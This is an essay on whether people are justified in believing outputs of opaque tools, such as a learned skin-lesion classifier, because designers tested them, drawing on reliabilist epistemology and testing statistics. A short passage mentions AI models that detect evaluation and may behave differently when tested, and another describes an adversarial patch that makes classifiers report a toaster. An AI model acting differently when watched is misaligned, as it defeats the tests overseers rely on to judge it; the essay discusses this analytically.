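# Trusting a tool because its designers tested it: from tested reliability to justified belief

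## The argument and its premises

People routinely believe the outputs of tools whose workings they could not describe. A nurse reads 38.9 °C on a digital thermometer and believes that her patient has a fever. A doctor photographs a mole, runs the photo through an image classifier (software that sorts pictures into categories), reads "diseased" and believes that the mole is a skin cancer. Neither could say much about how the device produced its output. Most people would still call the nurse's belief sensible, and a common defence of it is that the thermometer's designers tested it. The doctor can offer the same defence for believing the classifier.

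The nurse and the doctor both rely on the designers to have built and tested the device well, instead of checking it themselves. We can call this "design dependence", though philosophers have no settled term for it. An engineer at the thermometer company can explain the reading even if the nurse cannot, but there may be nobody who can explain the classifier's output, including the people who built it. So the doctor's defence has to work even if nobody can explain the output.

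### The argument in steps

People seldom spell the defence out. In full it needs five premises:

1. The designers tested the tool thoroughly, and it did well.
2. Doing well in such tests is good evidence that the tool is reliable.
3. The present use resembles the tests in the respects that matter.
4. A belief based on the output of a reliable tool is justified.
5. The user may take premises 1 to 3 from the designers, without checking them herself.

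Therefore the user's belief in the output is justified, and she does not need an explanation of the output to hold it.

None of the premises is about how the tool works, so the conclusion does not require an explanation of how it works. The most similar published view is computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán has developed. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defends a version in which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. In this version, the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable lie outside its inner workings. They include not only test results but also the competence of the experts involved and the standards of the research community around them.

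### Programmed tools and learned ones

A digital thermometer has a sensor whose electrical resistance changes with temperature, and a chip that converts resistance into degrees using a formula an engineer wrote. A programmer could likewise write a rule for moles, such as flagging any that are wider than six millimetres and have a ragged border, but modern image classifiers are usually built differently.

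A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The designers feed in a photograph whose correct label they already have, and the network returns a score for "diseased". A formula called the loss function turns the gap between score and label into a penalty, L. Back-propagation then works backwards through the chain to calculate, for every weight w, how much L would change if w changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over thousands of photographs until the penalties are low. The designers can describe exactly the photographs, network layout, loss function and step size they chose. But they did not write the rule that leads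 from pixels to "diseased", which exists only in the final weights. As Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, anyone with access can inspect every weight, so in a strictly mathematical sense nothing about the network is hidden. But people generally cannot work out from the weights a logic (if there is one) that they could state in terms of moles and skin.

The same is true of systems much larger than a mole classifier. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the company's language models learn in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

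### A running example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company trains a neural network to classify photographs of skin lesions as diseased or healthy. Before training, it sets aside a test set of photographs showing 1,000 diseased lesions and 1,000 healthy ones, each diagnosed by a pathologist. The company uses these photographs only to measure how often the network is right, not to adjust its weights.

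| | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 diseased lesions | 900 | 100 (missed) |
| 1,000 healthy lesions | 950 | 50 (false alarms) |

The 90% rate on diseased cases is the tool's sensitivity, and the 95% rate on healthy cases is its specificity. Overall, the tool is right on 1,850 of the 2,000 test cases, or 92.5%. No one, including the company, can state the rule it follows. The doctor has read these figures in the company's leaflet and knows nothing else about the tool.

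### What the terms mean

Philosophers use "believe" to mean, roughly, taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief adds that this need not involve active reflection, so the nurse believes the patient has a fever as soon as she treats it as a fact. The argument is about belief, which is different from a decision to act. A doctor who removes a flagged mole to be safe may think it is probably harmless, and her decision could be a good one even if she would not be justified in believing that the mole is diseased.

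A justified belief is one that a person holds on adequate grounds or has formed in a proper way. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives beliefs about nearby objects seen in good light as clear cases, and contrasts them with beliefs based on wishful thinking or shoddy guesswork. Most philosophers hold that a justified belief can be false. If the doctor's patient turns out to be one of the false alarms, the doctor was wrong but may still have been justified. One error therefore does not refute the argument, nor does one lucky hit support it.

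Reliability here means a tool's tendency to give correct outputs under stated conditions of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts how David Armstrong, in 1973, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Alvin Goldman, who founded process reliabilism (the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it), deliberately left vague how high the rate of correct outputs must be. It can be below 100%, but it presumably has to be well above 50%. A tendency also covers cases that haven't been tested. The company's 1,850 correct classifications show what the tool did on one set of photographs, whereas the doctor needs to know what it would do with a photograph outside that set. Premise 2 is supposed to let her infer the second from the first.

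Some writers apply the word "reliable" only to the tool, while others apply it to the whole process by which a person forms a belief. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, insist on the difference. They imagine a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator concludes that the object is a door beyond any reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but one person's way of forming beliefs from it may be reliable and the other's unreliable. Premise 4 moves straight from a reliable tool to a justified belief and leaves out how the user interprets the screen.

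A defeater is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater takes away the grounds for the belief without suggesting that it is false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and then the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them. For the doctor, a laboratory report of healthy tissue would be a rebutting defeater. News that the clinic's camera distorts colours would be an undercutting defeater, because the mole might still be diseased but the output would no longer be much reason to think so. The argument's conclusion therefore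 needs the implicit condition "unless she has a defeater".

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, or cannot state this in terms they understand. Schmidt and Blatt adopt Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. The thermometer is opaque to the nurse but not to its engineer. The classifier is opaque to everyone, which philosophers say can happen in several ways. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output, in terms a person can assess, so "The network's weights produced a score of 0.93", though true, is not an explanation in this sense.

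### Reasons the believer has, and how the belief arose

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and the disagreement affects what the five premises have to establish. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is within the believer's perspective, such as the reasons she could find by reflection. Externalists hold that it can depend in part on facts she may have no access to, especially whether the way she formed the belief tends to lead to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* frames the dispute as whether two people who are exactly alike on the inside are justified in the same beliefs.

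Suppose two doctors have the same training and have read the same leaflet. One has the classifier the company tested. Because of a shipping mistake, the other has a corrupted copy that is wrong half the time, and she has not used it long enough to notice. Each reads "diseased" and believes it. An internalist has to treat the two alike. An externalist can say that only the doctor with the working copy has a justified belief, even though the other did nothing differently. Beddor acknowledges that this makes justification partly a matter of luck, and that some philosophers find this disconcerting.

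A well-known case favours internalism. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters but has no evidence for or against his having any such power. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour judged the belief unjustified. A doctor who finds an unlabelled app on a hospital tablet, knows nothing about it and believes whatever it displays is in the same position, however good the app is. Some externalists accept that Norman is justified. Others require the believer to meet some condition in addition to reliability, and their view still counts as externalism because reliability remains part of the requirement.

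On an externalist reading, the argument depends mostly on premise 4. If the classifier is reliable in the present use, the doctor's belief is justified, and the tests matter chiefly as evidence of this for third parties. On an internalist reading, premise 4 as worded is false and must be replaced with something like "a belief is justified if the believer has good reason to think the tool reliable and has no defeater." Premise 5 then becomes indispensable, since the doctor's only reason is what the company has told her. The replacement also implies that the doctor with the corrupted copy is justified, which externalists will dislike. Computational reliabilism, as Schmidt and Blatt read it, requires both that the process is in fact reliable and that somebody can give reasons for thinking so. That seems closest to what people have in mind when they say that the designers tested the tool, since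 they mean both to claim that it works and to give a reason for believing it.

### Which premise each objection attacks

Premise 1 is a claim about what the designers did, and the doctor usually has only their word for it. The company might have picked easy photographs, or run several tests and published only the best result. The premise would then be false because the testing was not thorough, even if the leaflet's figures were accurate.

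Other critics attack premise 2. They grant that the testing was honest and careful but deny that a good score shows reliability. Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels as a check, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score was not simply due to the network's capacity to memorise. Durán holds that, whatever the score, they had no justification for believing anyone a criminal based on facial traits.

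The objection to premise 3 is that the clinic differs from the test. Statisticians call a difference between the cases in testing and the cases in use a distribution shift, and different cameras or skin tones would be enough to produce one. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, refers to an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world performance in general-purpose AI. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If such a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more realistic test cases may not restore the resemblance that premise 3 asserts.

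Internalists reject premise 4 as it stands, but externalists can doubt it too. The company's figures describe a batch of photographs, half of which show disease, but the doctor has a single patient from a population in which disease may be much rarer. Schmidt and Blatt add that how often a tool must be correct to justify belief should depend on the moral stakes, so 92.5% might be enough for sorting holiday pictures but not for detecting cancer.

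Premise 5 is about trust between people. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg traces reliance on an instrument back to reliance on the people who made it, which raises the question of whether designers deserve that reliance when they cannot explain their own product. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that existing accounts do not easily reconcile the use of opaque AI with the networks of trust on which science depends. Schmidt and Blatt consider certification the most important resource for most users, which would make the designers' own word a poor substitute.

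The objection from opacity is harder to place because it has two versions. Some may mean that premise 4 leaves out a condition, and that nobody is justified in believing an output that nobody can explain, however reliable the tool. Others may mean that nobody can be confident of premises 2 and 3 without insight into the learned rule. Duede argues for the second version. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but denies that test performance alone can justify them, since networks with equally good scores can behave very differently in use and opacity makes it hard to weed out the bad ones. Other evidence of reliability could in principle make up for the missing explanation if the trouble lies in the evidence for premises 2 and 3, but it would not help the doctor if explanation is itself a condition of justified belief.

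## How a user depends on the people who built and tested a tool

According to Premise 5, the doctor may take the company's word about its tests without checking it. She could hardly check the leaflet's figures herself, because she would need hundreds of photographs of lesions that a pathologist had already diagnosed. The nurse would need a laboratory reference thermometer. Both rely on people they have never met, and to support the premise we need to explain why they may do so.

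Users would often gain little from hearing how the tool works. A Cambridge thesis, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, gives the example of a physician who tells a patient in detail how she worked out the doses and timings of a cancer treatment. The patient lacks the expertise to recognise these details as evidence for the plan, so it is unclear how they could help her justify her belief in it. The nurse would be in much the same position if an engineer showed her the thermometer's circuit diagram. The engineer's understanding probably helps her mainly because it lets him find and correct faults that she would miss.

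### What users may expect of makers

In *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg (2017) tries to explain what makes this reliance reasonable. He thinks relying on a thermometer differs from relying on a speaker, because a speaker who asserts something gives her hearers something like a promise and a thermometer does not. But people design and make thermometers for others to use, and the social practices that have grown up around this work have norms of reliability and of interpretability (roughly, that a user should be able to tell what a reading means). These practices entitle the user to expect that the makers have met both norms. If the makers change a familiar instrument in a way that affects its use, she may also expect that somebody will have told her.

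This gives the nurse a reason she can find by reflection. Goldberg compares it with judging a stranger's word. Most people know that used-car sellers tend to be unreliable and that people giving directions tend to be reliable, so they can judge what a seller or passer-by tells them even if they have never met. Similarly, anyone familiar with social practices can infer that people probably follow the norms of a practice that is legitimate and ongoing. The nurse doesn't need to know who made her thermometer, as long as she knows roughly how equipment gets onto a hospital ward. The doctor can reason in the same way, but her inference is weaker because the practice of testing learned classifiers is much newer, and she may have no clear idea what its norms are.

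Goldberg's account also has an externalist part. When an instrument proves unreliable on some occasion, he argues, whether the user's belief was justified depends partly on whether the designers or manufacturers failed to meet an expectation she was entitled to have. If the unreliability reflects such a failure, it can defeat her justification even though she knows nothing about it. If it doesn't, her belief may be false and still justified. One could object that such a belief is justified only "subjectively". Goldberg replies that it is hard to press this objection without implying that every false belief is unjustified, which he finds implausible.

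Goldberg applies the account to an old example. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The man's belief is true and seems justified, yet most people would deny that he knows the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper convinced most of them that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Goldberg argues that whether the clock example is a Gettier case depends on whether there are also practices of maintaining instruments. If people are supposed to wind their clocks and notice when they stop, the man was entitled to expect this, and the owner's neglect can defeat his justification. His belief would then be true but unjustified, so it would not be a Gettier case. This might apply to a station clock, but not to a clock in an abandoned house, which nobody is expected to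 look after. Goldberg grants that the details raise difficult questions and that some philosophers will dislike the idea that Gettier cases may be rarer than they thought.

Goldberg's account treats two failures of the doctor's classifier differently. If it flags a healthy mole, the company has not necessarily breached any expectation, since it warns of some false alarms in its leaflet, and the doctor's belief may still be justified. If she received a corrupted copy, the company's failure defeats her justification, because users can presumably expect a medical company to check that the software it ships is the software it tested. A simple reliabilist would also call her belief unjustified, but could say only that she was unlucky in her copy, whereas on Goldberg's account the company failed to do what she could expect of it.

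A harder case is a fault that nobody could have been expected to find. Suppose the network misreads lesions under a certain greenish light, and the company missed this despite testing as carefully as anyone in the field does. The company has breached an expectation if users are entitled to expect a device that works, but not if they are entitled to expect only that it followed accepted testing practice. A thermometer that has been through accepted testing will seldom have such a hidden fault, because an engineer who understands the sensor can work out the conditions in which it will fail and test them. A learned classifier is much more likely to have one, and we can't use Goldberg's account to decide whether the company breached an expectation until somebody settles which expectation the practice supports.

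Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a different standard in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. On their view, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function, and one source of its function is what its designers made it to do. (These are obligations in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood, so the system need not be a moral agent.) A classifier designed to detect skin cancer would fall short of this standard if it made errors under greenish light, however well its designers had tested it. The verdict is clear, but the designers have a good deal of control over the standard. The company could say it designed the tool only for photographs taken in white light, and the same error would then fall outside the tool's function. The doctor would still need to know what the company had decided and whether her clinic's lamps give white light.

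### Instruments and testimony

Goldberg argues that relying on an instrument involves relying on people. In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Ernest Sosa argued for a dependence in the other direction, that knowledge from testimony (what other people say or write) presupposes knowledge from instruments. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) summarises his argument. Nobody has direct access to another person's mind, so a hearer learns what a speaker thinks only through language, which Sosa counts as an instrument. If Sosa is right, a doctor who takes the company's word by reading its leaflet is still relying on an instrument.

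Sosa holds that people may accept what their senses deliver by default, but need a rational basis for accepting what an instrument delivers. That basis is the instrument's track record. Each time the instrument proves right, the user gains some support for its reliability, until she takes its reliability for granted. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, quotes the condition that the instrument must be "so constituted and situated" that it would not easily deliver a falsehood in the relevant field. An accurate thermometer lying on a radiator is well constituted for taking a patient's temperature but badly situated.

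Freiman objects that Sosa looks only at the individual user, not her social and technical surroundings, and never explains how she finds out that the instrument was right. This last gap matters for the doctor. When she removes a mole that the classifier flagged, a pathologist tells her whether it was cancerous. But she seldom removes a mole that the classifier called healthy, so she seldom learns about a miss. She could build what looks like an excellent track record with a tool that misses one diseased lesion in ten.

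Other accounts of instruments have problems more closely related to opacity. Keith Lehrer required a user to be able to defend the instrument's trustworthiness against objections, but as Freiman notes, he did not say how much she must know about its inner workings to do so. Alan Millar held that a driver can know from the gauge how much fuel she has, because the fuel causes the reading and she has learned to recognise what the reading indicates. Freiman worries that if the causal chain is a black box, it cannot be part of what justifies her belief. That would be a problem for most drivers, who could not describe the chain in their own cars, though they can at least suppose that a mechanic could.

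Grindrod extends Sosa's view to machine learning, using Google Maps, Google Translate and cancer detection as examples. He argues that a user is not justified in believing an app's output without some positive reason to consider the app reliable. He imagines an app that turns up on a man's phone and supposedly reports who has read his journal articles and whether they enjoyed them, with no account of how it works and no sign of who made it. Grindrod thinks the man has no default justification for believing it. A user's positive reason could be that she has found the app right in the past, or that a friend or the company has told her how accurate it is. She could also reason that the makers designed the app to be reliable and would not have released it otherwise.

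That last argument is very close to what the nurse and the doctor say about their devices. Grindrod considers it an adequate basis, though a weaker one when the user is less sure where the app came from. He adds that apps are in one way easier to judge than people, because their behavior is more stable and they have no intention to mislead. This is true of the app, but the company that sells it may intend to mislead, or may just withhold its worst results. Anyone who infers reliability from the app's release also assumes that the company would have noticed if the app were unreliable. An honest company with a poor test set might release a bad classifier, and the doctor who reasoned from its release could not tell that it was bad.

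### Trust in the tool, trust in its makers, or mere reliance

Many philosophers would say that the nurse only relies on her thermometer, though it is natural to say she trusts it. This distinction goes back to Annette Baier. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a teacher who uses a colleague's daily walk past the door at five to twelve as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague fails to appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. The teacher could feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot. On Baier's view, only people can betray us, so we can only trust people. When we seem to trust a bridge, we are relying on the bridge and trusting its engineers. Applied to premise 5, this means that the doctor relies on the classifier and trusts the company.

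Nguyen thinks this leaves something out. He describes a second kind of trust, which is relying on something while putting aside the question of whether it is reliable. A walker trusts firm ground this way, because she thinks about other things as she walks. When she crosses a field full of gopher holes, she still relies on the ground, but she tests every step. Nguyen believes that people trust without questioning because their minds are limited and they cannot check everything, and that this trust lets them make objects part of their own thinking and acting. That is why a climber whose rope fails feels something sharper than disappointment, similar to what people feel when their own memory fails.

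He also reads Goldberg as holding that trust in a designed object is trust in its designers, and gives two reasons why this isn't always so. First, the designers of some systems, including some that use machine learning, do not understand or control them. Second, a climber with an old rope has to decide whether to trust this rope, after all the falls it has taken, so the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant. The second reason limits premise 5 even for simple tools. The company's tests give the doctor evidence about the software as it left the company, but not about the scratched lens on the clinic's camera, and trusting the company cannot supply that evidence.

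Nguyen's account describes how people treat their tools, not how they should treat them. Koskinen separates felt trust from justified reliance, and says that a responsible scientist should not take up the unquestioning attitude towards an instrument without good reasons. *Caveat usor* (2023) goes further. It accepts that trust is useful in communities of knowers, but argues that users should stay vigilant and never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is, because any judgement that something is trustworthy could be wrong.

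The doctor may struggle to follow this advice in a busy clinic. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* deals with clinicians who cannot critically assess an output when they need it. If the system recommends treatment, a clinician who refuses takes a moral risk that she cannot justify at the time, so she is obliged to comply. She may intend to be vigilant but lack the means. The paper looks for a remedy in the design of the clinician's working environment. If that is right, she also depends on designers for her ability to be vigilant.

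### Systems that talk

Unlike a thermometer, which displays a number, a chatbot answers in sentences, and users often speak of what it "told" them. One could conclude that a chatbot is a kind of witness, and that the doctor's classifier should be compared to a colleague if it could talk.

Freiman rejects this. He says most philosophical accounts of testimony assume that a testifier intends to convey something, answers for the truth of what she says, and can be an object of trust. He argues that machines meet none of these conditions, and cites Elizabeth Fricker's description of recorded railway announcements as fake testimony. He also argues against treating a chatbot's output as the testimony of the many people who wrote its training text. Those people never intended to testify to what it produces, and treating them as its authors would draw attention away from the engineers and companies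 responsible for it.

Freiman also doesn't think that talking systems are instruments in the traditional sense, because accounts of instruments deal with the reliability of signs, such as a green light on a phone charger, and not with the content of sentences. He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a non-human source in natural language. Some philosophers would prefer to widen the notion of testimony. Freiman reports that Christopher Green does so, arguing that beliefs from machines and beliefs from people can have the same content, draw on the same abilities in the hearer and feel the same to her. Bell's recent master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, looks at ways of modelling AI systems as testifiers.

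Freiman's category identifies where a belief came from, but not when it is justified. Sosa's condition is still useful for judging justification. It requires that an instrument would not easily deliver a falsehood *in a given field*. A thermometer's field is temperature, and its makers can test the whole range in an afternoon. Systems that talk are special because they cover many fields. A chatbot will produce sentences about tax law, drug doses and the date of a battle, and it may be very reliable on one and poor on another. A user who hears that the designers tested it therefore still has to ask which fields they tested.

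In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) think that the lack of a responsible speaker has more serious consequences. They start from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to make a commitment, which the speaker must be ready to defend with reasons and back up in action. Most people agree that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. If so, machines cannot make assertions either, and a sentence on a screen is no reason to believe anything unless a human being vouches for the machine. People overlook this because somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for the machine long before the user turns it on. On this view, premise 5 describes the only thing that makes the doctor's output count as a reason.

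Sparrow and Flenady's own main example suggests a weaker conclusion. Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, because it does not grasp that red things are coloured or that they are not green. But Sparrow and Flenady accept, with Brandom, that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, provided that the two reliably go together. A person who has watched the parrot for a month can therefore make this inference without relying on anyone else's word. The doctor likewise needs good reason to think that "diseased" on the screen goes together with disease in the patient. She has not observed this herself, so in practice she needs someone who has observed it and will vouch for it.

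Sparrow and Flenady also say that the community must regard anyone who vouches for a tool as qualified and well placed to judge, for example because of her professional standing or her record. She need not always be able to explain the machine fully. It may be enough that she has observed over time that it is reliable. Her entitlement is never final, and they compare it to a judge's ruling at common law, which later judges can revise. It follows that opacity alone does not prevent anyone from vouching for a tool, a point Koskinen disputes.

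### Koskinen's argument that nobody can answer for an opaque tool

Koskinen writes about science, where most results come from teams and no member can check everything the others have done. She endorses what she calls the necessary trust view, that such teams can produce knowledge only if their members trust one another. A scientist has to trust her colleagues to be honest and careful, and she has to trust their value judgements, because research involves deciding which errors are worse than others. Scientific communities back up this trust with training, documentation and peer review, so it is not naive. It is still trust in Baier's sense, so it can only be placed in someone who can take responsibility.

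Ordinary instruments fit into this picture easily. A biologist may have no idea how her microscope works, but somebody does, and she can trust that person to have built it properly. Koskinen borrows a distinction from Paul Humphreys to explain why some AI systems are different. The microscope is opaque to the biologist only by accident, because she could learn how it works. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about it that matters. Koskinen holds that many AI applications are opaque in this way to everyone, including their developers. Her argument can be set out as follows:

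1. Scientists may depend on an instrument they do not understand only if they can trust somebody who takes responsibility for it.
2. Nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument without fully grasping how it works.
3. Nobody fully grasps how an essentially opaque AI application works.

So scientists' dependence on such applications conflicts with the necessary trust view. Koskinen does not conclude that scientists should stop using them. She grants that the applications are very useful and that computational reliabilism, Durán's view, describes well how scientists use them. But she objects that it covers reliability and not responsibility, so philosophers have no theory that fits both the practice and the need for trust.

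Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and her AI system could together form a single agent that takes responsibility for the result. Spyridon Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for such extended agents, but only if the human part can respond when something goes wrong. A scientist will probably notice if her classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but she probably won't notice a less obvious mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor, arguing that people do not monitor their own memories either. But he expects them to take care when they first adopt a tool, and Koskinen doubts that anyone can take enough care over a system that neither they nor anyone they trust understands.

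The toaster example comes from a real experiment by Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. Koskinen says that the reason the attack works is not entirely clear, although developers who know about it can take it into account. A defender of design dependence could find this somewhat reassuring, because people found the weakness by testing and could do something about it without fully explaining it. It is less reassuring that they found it only after someone thought to look for it.

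### The reply from AlphaFold2

*Of opaque oracles* offers a counterexample from scientific practice. AlphaFold2 is a neural network, built by Google DeepMind, that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can say fully what it learned in training. The paper argues that scientists can rely on such a system without having to trust anyone who understands it, as long as researchers have compellingly and empirically established its reliability for the purpose at hand, and the evaluators were trustworthy and did the evaluation properly.

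AlphaFold2 has an unusually good test record. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out by experiment but not yet published. They give the competing teams only the sequences, and independent assessors compare each prediction with the experimental result. In 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. The system also gives each part of a predicted shape a confidence score from 0 to 100. These scores match actual accuracy fairly well, so a biologist can see which parts of a prediction to disregard.

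The reply is that Koskinen's first premise is false. On this view, trustworthy people are still needed, but they only have to take responsibility for the evaluation of the instrument, whereas Koskinen thinks somebody must take responsibility for the instrument itself. The reply seems right about AlphaFold2. It would be strange to tell a biologist that she may not rely on a prediction because no one can explain the network, when it has done so well on proteins whose shapes its designers could not have looked up.

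But the example supports premise 5 less than it may seem to. The CASP organisers chose the proteins, kept the answers secret and left the scoring to independent assessors, so a biologist does not have to take DeepMind's word for the result. The mole company chose its own photographs and ran its own test. Its leaflet also gives one set of figures for all lesions and doesn't indicate which outputs deserve less confidence. AlphaFold2 shows that people can reasonably rely on an opaque system after excellent testing by outsiders, but the doctor has only the designers' own testing.

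Medical classifiers involve many value judgements, whereas predicting protein shapes involves few. Grindrod mentions a system for detecting cancer in biopsies whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely and took much less precaution against false alarms. They made that choice deliberately and can defend it. But nobody at the mole company chose which 100 diseased lesions its network would miss. If most of these are cases of one rare and aggressive cancer, using the network in effect treats some patients' lives as less important than others', and an overall sensitivity of 90% would not reveal this. A more detailed evaluation could, so this is perhaps less an objection to the reply than a reason to set a high standard for establishing reliability "for the purpose at hand".

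Philosophers who accept AlphaFold2's success still disagree about what it means for scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established scientific principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third. Duede argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning models are new to philosophy.

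### Peters on taking responsibility

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that somebody must take responsibility for the tool. He mainly disputes Koskinen's second premise. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding how it works inside, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters argues that Koskinen relies on the first, stronger reading, and that defenders of the necessary trust view need only the second, weaker one, which developers of opaque systems can satisfy.

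Peters gives two examples against the stronger reading. Parents are commonly liable for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they do not fully understand why he does what he does and his brain is more complex than any existing AI system. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either. If taking responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions, and Peters considers that absurd.

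The example of the child shows that people can be liable for something they do not understand, but it is less clear that this helps the doctor. Parents can agree to pay for a window their son broke without knowing whether he will break another. Similarly, a company that promises to compensate injured patients has accepted responsibility in one sense, but has given the doctor little evidence about the mole in front of her. The promise is some evidence, since a company that expected many errors might not make it. She needs someone who is answerable for the tool and also has good grounds for calling it reliable.

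The example of the scientist is harder for Koskinen, who had partly anticipated it. She says the private thoughts behind a scientific claim do not matter, because the scientist has to give a public justification that others can examine. An opaque system may offer only an approximate analysis after the fact. Peters answers that scientists' stated reasons are often rationalisations after the fact too, and that software can produce similar ones for opaque models. He seems right that people are poor at reporting how they think. But if a scientist publishes a proof or a set of measurements, others can check it whether or not it played any part in how she reached her conclusion. A classifier that displays the word "diseased" gives the doctor no such evidence to check. The public evidence in the doctor's case is about the classifier's performance, and Peters says developers should supply more of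 it by explaining why they made their design choices, what they did to avoid errors, and why the system suits its intended use.

Peters also limits Koskinen's third premise. Many systems that scientists use, such as linear regression and decision trees, are fully transparent, and he cites Cynthia Rudin's finding that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Rudin's claim is about structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a table of ages and blood pressures. It may not hold for photographs, which are grids of pixels, so the mole company might not be able to replace its network with a model a doctor could follow.

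Finally, Peters warns that Koskinen's position could make it too easy for companies to avoid blame. If nobody can take responsibility for an opaque system, its makers have an excuse for every failure, even though they chose to build and sell it. This is a good reason to prefer his weaker reading, but that reading also requires the makers to be able to ensure that the system is reliable. The thermometer company can do this partly by reasoning from how the sensor works. Nobody can state the rule that the mole company's classifier follows, so the company has to rely very largely on its 2,000 test photographs when it answers for the classifier.

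## What successful tests show about reliability

According to premise 2, the classifier's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the company's test are good evidence that it is reliable. To judge that premise on its own, we can assume for now that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the doctor's patients resemble the people in the test photographs. Even then, a different 2,000 photographs from the same population would have produced slightly different figures by chance.

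### The margin of error in the leaflet

Let p be the share of all diseased lesions in that population that the classifier would detect. If the company picked its n diseased lesions at random, the share it measured will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. With p near 0.9 and n = 1,000, this is 0.0095, or about one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval covers roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured value. Wilson's method, a common refinement, gives intervals of 88.0% to 91.7% for the sensitivity and 93.5% to 96.2% for the specificity. If many companies ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

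These intervals are narrow enough for most purposes, and calculating them doesn't require knowing how the network works. The same formula would apply to a pathologist or a coin. So when the claim is only that a tool is right about nine times in ten, premise 2 is well supported even if the tool is opaque.

The intervals are much wider for small groups of patients. If only 20 of the diseased lesions were cases of a rare cancer and the classifier detected 18 of them, its measured sensitivity for that cancer would also be 90%, but the interval would run from 70% to 97%. A doctor who mostly sees patients at risk of that cancer would learn little from the leaflet.

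Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this kind of guarantee holds only before the developers draw their sample. At that stage, the company can be confident that the measured rate will probably be close to the true one. But the photographs it then draws may happen to be an unusually easy set, and the company could not tell this from the score alone.

They also warn that developers can use a test set only once. Suppose the company trained twenty networks, each of which would detect exactly 90% of diseased lesions in the long run, and kept whichever scored best on the test set. If the networks' errors were unrelated, the winner would score about 91.8% on average, although it was no better than the others. Networks usually make some of their errors on the same photographs, so the real effect would be smaller. To get an unbiased figure, the company would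 have to retest the winner on photographs that were not used to choose it.

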